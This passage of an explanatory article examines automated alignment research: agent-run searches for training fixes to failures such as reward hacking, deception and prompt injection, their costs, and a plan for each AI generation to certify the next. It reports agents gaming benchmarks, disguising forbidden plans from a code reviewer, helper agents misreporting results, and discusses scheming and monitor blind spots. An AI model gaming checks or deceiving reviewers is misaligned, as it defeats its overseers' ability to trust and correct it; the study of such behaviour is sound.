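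One weak benchmark can therefore sharply lower a score. The best method for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) scored 26%, the lowest of the ten. It closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third.

The team also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the winning method closed 71% of the headroom on its own benchmark. It closed 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. A larger trial with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, gave much the same result. So the agents' success depended on people assembling several good benchmarks for each failure. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses by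 hand.

### Results for the ten failures

The headroom figures below and the sizes of the larger models come from the version that Anthropic published in August:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed | Larger model used to retest the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success | 96% | 2 times the size |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false | 82% | 4.5 times |
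| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its input | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
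| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the team used different benchmarks for each failure and five target models, each with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The team picked models with plenty of room to improve.

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the team also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method only if the new score's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had a few hundred questions, so a method could lower a score by 11 to 13 points and still pass. For all ten failures, the winning method lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the winner for reward hacking also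 lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The claim in Anthropic's announcement that the fixes work "without degrading capabilities" is too generous.

**Held-out benchmarks.** For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the known benchmarks. But the team chose the held-out benchmarks to test the same underlying failure, and some closely resembled the ones the agents had worked on. For power seeking, the agents improved the model's behaviour in one set of text adventure games, and the held-out test was another set from the same collection.

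**Larger models.** The gains also persisted when the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test on these models. The larger models are still small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

**Petri audits.** No one used Petri to choose among the methods, so it is the most independent test in the main experiment. Petri's judge gave the worst behaviour in each conversation a score from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

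The improvement varied a lot, at least between the two failures for which the team gives detailed scores. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way. The same method had closed 82% of the headroom on the deception benchmarks, so a laboratory that looked only at those would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

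For these two failures, the team also audited lower-ranked methods. A mid-ranked method for deception did as well in the audit as the winner. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The work of getting from the middle of the leaderboard to the top may therefore have done little beyond raising benchmark scores. Chen and his co-authors are cautious about this conclusion because they audited only four methods for each failure, and small models trained for half an hour may not have been able to improve further.

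### Fixing many failures at once

Fixing one fault can make another worse, so the team also had agents try to reduce ten kinds of harm together. The list differed somewhat from the earlier one and included child safety and emotional reliance. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight GPUs, for a total of about 16,000 GPU-hours per model.

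The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. The agents were now optimising the Petri score itself, so these drops are weaker evidence than the earlier audit results.

Reducing one of the ten harms didn't interfere much with reducing the others, but safety did conflict with helpfulness. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so the team rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions broke this rule, and some of them also broke another. The best version that passed scored 22 on the team's combined measure. Without the rule, a less useful version that scored 48 would have passed.

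### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team paid 28 people to propose training methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas in total. The team then wrote the code and trained the models.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. All nine human ideas scored zero on reward hacking and social bias. A method scores zero if it fails to improve one of the benchmarks or damages a capability too much.

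The people were at a serious disadvantage because they had one attempt and never saw a result, while an agent whose first method scored zero could find out which benchmark caused the zero and fix the problem. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and choosing the highest favours methods that were lucky. The benchmarks have about 200 questions on average. If a model's true score on one that size is 80% and its baseline was 60%, chance alone will typically move the result by about 7 percentage points of headroom.

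Luck can't explain the widest gaps, such as 67% against 10% on jailbreaks. It might explain some of the gap on deception, where the agents closed 82% and the best of only six human ideas closed about 68%. That idea and the agents' winning method were both built on training the model towards its own honest answers. Anthropic's announcement gives more prominence to a wider gap on deception, 85% against 20%, but this compares the average of the best methods from several runs with the average of all the human ideas.

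Chen and his co-authors see this as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. The team ran 30 searches that each began from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting points, and the results were similar. In April, giving each agent a different direction had seemed to help a lot. In August, teams of agents that began with five different ideas explored more widely at first, but within about 20 attempts they had settled on the same few approaches as the others. All the agents had read the same literature survey, which may have mattered more than where they started. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods were versions of one published technique.

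### What $4 an hour leaves out

Chen and his co-authors put the price of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour, nearly 38 times as much, but the agents worked many more hours. Five agents running for the full 48 hours, in a search that covered 150 or more methods, would cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960. One human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200 before any testing.

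That is still a very good deal, but the $960 covers only inference, which means running the language model that does the agent's thinking. It excludes:

- **Training.** At half an hour each, 150 methods need about 75 GPU-hours, and testing them takes more.
- **Benchmarks.** People had to find or build them and check them by hand.
- **Human review.** Someone has to understand a method before relying on it.

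Review could easily become the largest expense. Suppose a person needs ten minutes (an invented figure) to read each agent's short paper. Reading 150 of them would take 25 hours and cost $3,750 at the same rate of $150 an hour, about four times as much as the agents. A laboratory could save most of this money by reading only about the winning methods, but then it would know little about how the agents arrived at them.

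Longer records are harder to read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which each run left a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong or biased impressions. The short papers in Anthropic's study are a sensible response to this problem, because an agent had to explain its method clearly before testing it.

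### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts

After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their private reasoning. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to get a forbidden plan past the code reviewer by disguising it. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

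The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the 2.4% figure includes only what the monitors caught. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious case, so it was judging copies of itself. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors caught most of the cheating, since this model still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

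The main experiment used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. In future, people may want a model they already trust to align a more capable successor. As an early test, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. This version had some early training with alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It had to reduce ten failures at once, and the team rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse, increased needless refusals, or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, or headroom, on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, reached 72%.

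This is a more encouraging result than April's trial on a production model, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so 65% is not a held-out result. It is also the best of many attempts.
- The successor was barely stronger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the unfinished Opus 158.
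- Developers often train a model further on other tasks, and the team didn't check whether the improvement would survive that.

Anthropic also says the solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, measured by the number of training examples. The two are not directly comparable, because production training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, and the test covered ten failures.

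### Why the two studies don't make a cost curve

Anthropic reported a cost of $22 per agent-hour in April and $4 in August, but the two figures cover different things. The April figure, from Wen and colleagues, included the computing needed to train models as well as the use of Claude, while the August figure covers only inference. Without a breakdown of the April figure, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether an hour of the agent's own work became cheaper.

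The tasks and scales also differed. In April, 100% meant matching a model trained on correct labels, while in August it meant a perfect score on every benchmark. The 82% of headroom closed on deception in August therefore can't be compared directly with the 97% of the performance gap recovered in April.

Even with matching tasks and accounts, the price of an agent-hour would be the wrong thing to plot. An hour of an agent's time is an input, while the sequencing curve tracked the price of an output of known quality. A comparable curve for research agents would need repeated measurements with:

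1. **One task.** The target model, the failure and the tests would stay the same each time. A newer target model would start from a different baseline.
2. **A threshold on a hidden test.** For instance, a run might count as a success if it closes half the headroom on a test that the agents can't see.
3. **The full cost.** This includes inference, training, testing, failed attempts and human checking.
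4. **Several runs for each generation of agent.** When Chen and his co-authors repeated the same search, the results varied more than they did when the team removed parts of the agents' set-up.
5. **A task that nobody has published.** Newer models may have read about the winning methods from August, so they could do well on those tasks from memory.

Dividing the total cost by the number of successful runs would give the cost of one success. Suppose an older agent costs $1,000 a run, including checking, and succeeds in two runs out of ten. Each success then costs $5,000. If a newer agent costs $1,500 a run but succeeds in nine runs out of ten, each success costs about $1,670, a third as much.

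Anthropic has released the code for its August experiment, so an outside group could adapt it for this purpose. For each new model, ten full runs on one failure would require about 750 GPU-hours of training and up to $9,600 of inference at August's prices. Many research groups could afford that, but the runs would measure only alignment work in which an idea can be tested with half an hour of training.

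## The price of running an alignment experiment

Training a small model for half an hour is among the cheapest alignment experiments, at roughly $35 using the prices in Anthropic's August study. Most of that pays the person who reviews the result. Testing how a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) behaves over several days of work could cost more than $100,000. AI is quickly getting cheaper to use, so experiments on a model of fixed size should get cheaper too. But the model that most needs testing is usually the newest one, and the newest models keep getting more expensive to build and run.

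### One experiment, item by item

An alignment experiment has four costs: the research agent's work, the computing used to train the model, the evaluation runs, and human review.

In the August study, five agents working for 48 hours could work through about 150 methods. That is 1.6 agent-hours per method, or $6.40 at $4 an hour. Training a small model with each method then took half an hour on one H200, an Nvidia GPU. The first column of the table below assumes that an H200 rents for $3 an hour, that testing takes another half hour on the same chip, and that a person spends ten minutes on the result at $150 an hour.

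The second column is an invented example. Suppose a frontier model works alone for three days at a time and does something harmful in 20% of runs, and a new training method cuts that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 runs of each version, or 28,800 hours of the model's work in total. The example assumes that each of those hours costs $4 and that a person spends an hour on each of the 60 or so harmful runs.

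| | 30-minute run on a small model | Three-day test of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | $6.40 | $288 |
| Training | $1.50 | not public |
| Evaluation runs | $1.50 | $115,200 |
| Human review | $25.00 | $9,000 |
| Total | $34.40 | about $124,000, plus training |

Human review is the largest cost of the small experiment, much as checking was the largest cost of feature labels. Evaluation accounts for nearly all the cost of the large experiment. Researchers could reuse the same 200 runs of the original model to compare many methods, but each additional method would still cost about $61,000.

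GPUs become the larger expense well before a model reaches the frontier. On these assumptions, the GPUs for 150 small experiments cost $450, about half as much as the agents. The August team had 12 agents work for a week on a much larger open model. The agents would have cost about $8,000 at the same hourly rate, and the 16,000 GPU-hours about $48,000.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Only one of these costs, the use of AI models, has good price records. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched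 that score for $0.0004 a question.

A 13-fold annual fall means that the cost halves about every three months. The cost of sequencing took 14 months to halve on average over NHGRI's series, and about five months in its fastest years, from October 2007 to October 2011. (Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports Epoch's own figure for sequencing, a 1.84-fold fall per year, which is almost the same as NHGRI's average.) By this measure, AI is benefiting from a much faster fall in costs than the genome project did.

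Other studies found slower price declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that the listed price per token for models of equal capability fell only about 40% a year.

| Record | What it follows | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
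| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score with the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper (1.4 to 2.4 by other methods) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark on the top-scoring model | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer |

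### Why the records disagree

The records disagree partly because they follow different models. Someone who always switched to the best bargain would see prices like those in the first two rows. Zhu includes every model with a listed price and a capability estimate, even the expensive ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest price in the more capable half of Zhu's sample fell by only 37% a year. How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a high score on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of a low score by a factor of only 1.7. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Zhu defined the more capable half by the median of January 2025. Many cheap models had passed that median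 by 2026, so we would expect a slow fall based on the other two findings.

The rate of decline also depends on the period chosen. Half of the decline Zhu found came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

Price per token can also be misleading, because models differ in how many tokens they use. An earlier Epoch series measured price per token, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues instead priced whole benchmark runs, partly because reasoning models write out long chains of thought and so can cost more per question even when each token is cheaper.

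Agents make this harder because they reread the same material at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of running a coding agent at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. At the lowest thinking effort, text the agent had already sent made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. The text the agent wrote made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

The most useful figure for an experiment would be the price of a completed task. Zhu tried to calculate how that price changed and got a 36% annual rise, a 120% rise or a 38% fall, depending on the method and the months covered. All three estimates are compatible with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. For this reason, Zhu withdrew an earlier per-task result in the latest version of the paper. Zhu's findings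 don't contradict Epoch's, since Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices.

The evidence is weakest for the kind of work a research agent does. None of Epoch's five benchmarks involves running experiments. The closest benchmark in these records is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given score on it fell 4.7-fold a year, but they had data on so few models that the margin of error runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half.

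Laboratories also have to change models to get most of the saving. Zhu found that the listed price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year. If a laboratory switches to a newer agent halfway through a project, it can't easily tell whether a better result came from the method or from the agent.

### What cheaper AI does to the bill

Suppose that AI models become ten times cheaper to use in a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grows much more slowly, by about 1.3 times a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In the small experiment, the agent's cost would fall from $6.40 to $0.64 and the GPU's from $3.00 to about $2.30. The total would fall from $34.40 to about $28, because the $25 for human review would stay the same. If the experiment needed no human review, its total would fall by about two-thirds, from $9.40 to $2.94.

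The three-day test should benefit far more, since most of its cost comes from using a model. A tenfold fall in that cost would cut the evaluation runs from $115,200 to $11,520, but only if researchers kept testing a model of the same capability, and by then there would be a newer model that needed testing.

### The model that matters keeps growing

The top-scoring model can cost more to test each year even as the price of reaching a given score falls. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, if the price of using a model falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the better score costs ten times as much as the old one did. They note that some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, and that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested a high-effort version of o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. They warn that research slows when it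 costs more to test whether a change to a model worked.

Training costs are rising too. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training a frontier language model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. That figure is in dollars, so it already includes any savings from better hardware. The human genome stayed at about 3 billion bases throughout the Human Genome Project, so every fall in the price per base made the remaining work cheaper. Alignment researchers study models whose training needs, by that estimate, have grown faster than the price of computation has fallen.

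Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more hopeful about rising costs, arguing that models cost more per task because they are completing longer tasks. On the longest tasks that they complete about half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that share has not risen. This is a good reason to expect research agents to stay affordable. The comparison with human costs is less reassuring for evaluation, because the three-day runs in the example don't replace anyone's work. Researchers pay for them only to see what the model does, and longer tasks make each observation more expensive.

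An experiment on a new model isn't always slow, though. Claude Sonnet 5 worked through about one solution every 70 minutes on the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, because it changed only the training data and tested each version with automated conversations. Anthropic has not published what this cost.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Researchers could avoid much of the expense if methods found on small models also worked on large ones. The best evidence that they do seems to come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and those models also did better in Petri audits on almost all ten failures.

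That result supports using small models to find methods that help, but it gives little evidence about which method will help most, because the team retested only one method for each failure on the larger model and compared it with no training. To learn whether methods rank in the same order at both sizes, the team would need to test a range of good and bad methods on each model. If the order changed, a laboratory would have to repeat much of its search on the large model.

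The jump to a frontier model is also much bigger than 4.7-fold. The one published attempt at a similar jump, April's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, produced no clear gain. The August tests on larger open models and on Opus 4.8 don't show whether solutions found on small models work on large ones, because the agents searched for solutions on those larger models directly. A small model can't substitute for a large one if the failure appears only in tasks the small model can't do.

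### Failures that take days to appear

The agents used by Chen and his co-authors could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment was so short. The team worries that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. In that case, they expect alignment research to continue, but perhaps to improve more slowly than AI's capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

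Money can't fully solve this problem. Five agents that each waited three days for every result would need 90 days to test 150 methods, compared with two days in August. A laboratory could run all 150 tests at once, but the August agents made much of their progress by learning from one result before choosing the next method, and simultaneous tests would prevent that.

Capability researchers also have to test models on long tasks, so their work may slow down too. But they can often tell whether a task succeeded by checking the finished product, for example by running a program the model wrote. Alignment researchers need to find harmful actions taken during the task, and these may leave no trace in the product, so someone has to look through the whole record.

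### Forecasting results before running the experiment

As a remedy, the team proposes training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it, extending work that co-author Wen and others published in 2025. Laboratories could then reserve long experiments for the most promising ideas. The team also suggests teaching research agents to judge what to try first, when to stop an experiment early, and which short tests predict the results of long ones.

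Even a mediocre forecaster could save a lot of money. As an illustration with made-up success rates, suppose that five of every 100 ideas work and that each idea costs $61,000 to test, as in the example above. Testing all 100 would cost about $1.2 million per success. If a forecaster picked out 25 of them, including four of the five that work, testing only those would cost about $380,000 per success, around a third as much, but the laboratory would miss the fifth working idea.

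Such a forecaster would help most with large, long experiments, but it may be hard to train for them. It needs many past results to learn from, and few long experiments will be run at $61,000 each. A laboratory could instead train it on thousands of cheap experiments that are small and short, but its forecasts would then be reliable only if these resemble the large, long ones. The forecaster might also favour ideas similar to those that have worked before.

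Chen and his co-authors also propose forecasting the failures themselves. A model trained on data from past generations of AI would predict which new or rare faults the next generation will have, based on how its developers train it, what it can do and how related models have failed. Researchers could then build tests for those faults in advance. This forecaster would have even less data to learn from, since each generation adds only one example of how a model's faults differ from its predecessor's.

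## The plan to have each AI generation certify the next

Research agents can already raise a score that people have chosen for them. Several alignment researchers want to go much further and have each generation of AI help align the next and judge whether it is safe, until the chain reaches systems far more capable than people. The plan needs a test for each new model, and nobody has one that measures alignment directly. Agents could make evidence about a model much cheaper, but extra evidence adds little if all of it contains the same error.

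### How the chain would work

Jan Leike's 2022 plan began with an AI just good enough to help with alignment research. Carlsmith uses Leike's term for it, an "alignment MVP", and defines it as AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that does what people intend. If people could solve the whole problem without AI help, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to speed up the remaining work, and they might still be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't solve the whole problem themselves.

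OpenAI adopted the idea in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, would hand over more of the work to AI than Carlsmith would. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), he argues that human researchers should aim to make themselves obsolete. They would train agents somewhat smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks with known answers, and those agents would train smarter successors in much the same way. Carlsmith's alignment MVP might still need people to supervise and evaluate its work.

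Bowkis and colleagues turn these proposals into a sequence. People first confirm that a starting agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Each generation, Agent N, then helps to produce the next:

1. Copies of Agent N and human researchers develop alignment techniques for Agent N+1.
2. They combine all their evidence into an overall safety assessment (OSA), an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming.
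3. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2.

People do a smaller share of the work with each generation. Proponents hope that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the agents can always handle the next alignment problem.

A long series of assessments is reliable only if each one is very reliable. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, regardless of what happened before it, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. For a 95% chance that all ten are right, each would need about a 99.5% chance. Clymer accepts that errors might compound. He suggests that agents could keep a varied population of successors, which would fail in different ways and so notice one another's faults, but he doesn't know whether this would work.

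### What would count as finished

The genome project could count the bases that met its quality standard. The nearest equivalent here is an OSA that is calibrated and shows a low risk. Calibration means that the estimates match what happens. For example, if developers gave each of 100 models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming. Nobody could check this directly, because it would take hundreds of generations of AI and some way to find out afterwards which ones had schemed. There also seems to be no agreement on how low the risk has to be.

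Bowkis and colleagues point out that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the OSA should also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. If nobody could tell whether the research was right, the plan would fail even if Agent N+1 were harmless.

Clymer sets a more modest goal for people, who can stop once agents are more capable than the human researchers they replace and at least as trustworthy. A developer could test capability by removing recent safety research from an agent's training data and asking the agent to rediscover it. Clymer expects trustworthiness, which an OSA also tries to estimate, to be harder to verify.

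Nobody knows how many generations the chain needs, so nobody can calculate how much a cheaper agent-hour would save on the whole project.

### How honest agents could produce a wrong assessment

The plan could fail because an agent deliberately sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both aside and ask what could go wrong if the agents are honest and the research seems to succeed.

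The first problem is that developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm, so they have to judge it by proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Some work that looks routine also requires judgement. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, how to build a realistic situation, and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

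Capability researchers, who try to make AI more powerful, usually get feedback more easily than alignment researchers do. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the benchmark often measures roughly what they want. Carlsmith calls this "number go up". He adds that capability research also takes creativity and careful interpretation, so bad judgement would slow it down too. But a team that misjudges whether a model is safe may not get a second chance, while a capability team that misjudges a training run loses time and money and can try again.

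Mistakes in agents' work may also be harder to spot than mistakes in people's. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, and Bowkis and colleagues give three other reasons. Agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name. Agents also produce far more research than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece. And the argument for the safety of a superintelligence might rest on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

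In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm even though it lasted for decades, but in alignment, people might discover the error only after they had deployed the model.

This argument is strong for catastrophic failures but weaker for ordinary faults, which do give developers feedback. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. They don't measure whether reviewers miss errors more often in agents' alignment research than in people's, so their claim that agents' errors will be harder to find is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

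### Five clean tests

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten papers assume the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all fail together.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw. Researchers run five tests, each of which would miss the flaw 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. All five come back clean. The chance that the model is flawed anyway depends on how far the tests share their mistakes:

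| How the tests miss flaws | Chance that all five miss | Chance that the model is still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses independently of the others | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 1% of flaws are invisible to every test, and misses are otherwise independent | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% of flaws are invisible to every test, and misses are otherwise independent | 10% | 1.1% |
| All five always miss the same flaws | 20% | 2.2% |

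If the five tests are independent, the chance that they all miss a flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is 20%, the same as with one test. In the second row, a small shared blind spot makes the chance that all five miss about 32 times as high as with independent tests.

Blind spots that small are hard to detect. In the second row, any two tests would both miss a flaw 4.6% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. Researchers would have to plant about 300 flaws to have a 95% chance of finding even one that all five tests miss. AuditBench has only 14 kinds of hidden flaw, and researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of.

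More tests wouldn't solve the problem if they all miss the same flaws. If no test can detect 1% of flaws, a thousand tests would still miss at least that 1%. Reading the same DNA repeatedly helped because the errors were mostly unrelated, but copies of one AI agent share weights and training. An agent that makes tests a hundred times cheaper may therefore only produce more tests that miss the same flaws.

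Different tests can still help. A test that catches half of the flaws the other five can't detect would halve the blind spot, even if it was worse than the others at everything else. Spending money on a different method, a different company's model or a human expert may therefore reduce the risk more than spending the same amount on extra runs. Safety engineers can also map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but only where they know about the connections.

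### Two research questions that agents could not answer

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research that the agents can't have seen. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with two unpublished papers was such a test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An author of each paper graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference. One task was the question about language models' "personas", and the other was to find a way to detect when the data in a table no longer matches what a model expects.

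Kirgis and colleagues designed the test to avoid weaknesses in the two usual checks, automated scoring and peer review. Automated scoring works only for research with a fixed measure of success. Peer review can handle open-ended work, but reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted, which hides the cost of producing the rejected ones.

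The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The team stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a rewrite of unreadable drafts. The engineering went better than most of the team's collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

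The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other paper 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the first, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and the writing so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the second paper's logic, because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Within 14 hours it had rejected all six approaches it considered, with more than 100 hours left.

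Over 15 rounds of revision, an AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended accepting either agent's work, and it found many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again with a better design. Both also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts.

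The results are mixed for the certification plan. The AI reviewer found real faults, but both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. The agents were fairly honest. The team found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results in five known cases, and the main agent caught all five.

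So the agents failed openly, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that look like successes. The study can't show how often such failures would happen, but it shows how much expertise a check may need. Nguyen had spent months on the same question before he graded the agent's answer. On a new alignment problem, there may be nobody who has done that work. Grading also took experts days, which is one reason the team could study only two papers.

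The study has other limits:

- The graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and were co-authors of the study.
- Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, as they say themselves.
- The agents had to produce a paper. They couldn't simply report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed one of them into claiming that none existed.
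- Anthropic had restricted its strongest model's ability to do frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test that model properly.

To check whether Claude or its software had caused the problems, the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. Most of them appeared again. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed, whereas Claude had mostly used artificial changes. But it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for larger experiments.

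More capable models may well do better. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers when the team turned off its extended reasoning. Africa also commented on a draft of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, so its argument and this experiment are not completely independent.

### The case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith replies that people can put off much of the research that is hardest to evaluate. He places "normal science", in which people check ideas with experiments or mathematics, between "number go up" work and research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing. He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and thinks people have a good record of judging it. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can look inside a model, change it, and rerun the experiment at computer speed.

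Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that an alignment MVP needs mostly this kind of work. But he also says that a convincing case for its safety would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficult step. Carlsmith thinks that people may manage it for the first alignment MVP without much help from AI, and that the agents could then improve the tools for judging later ones.

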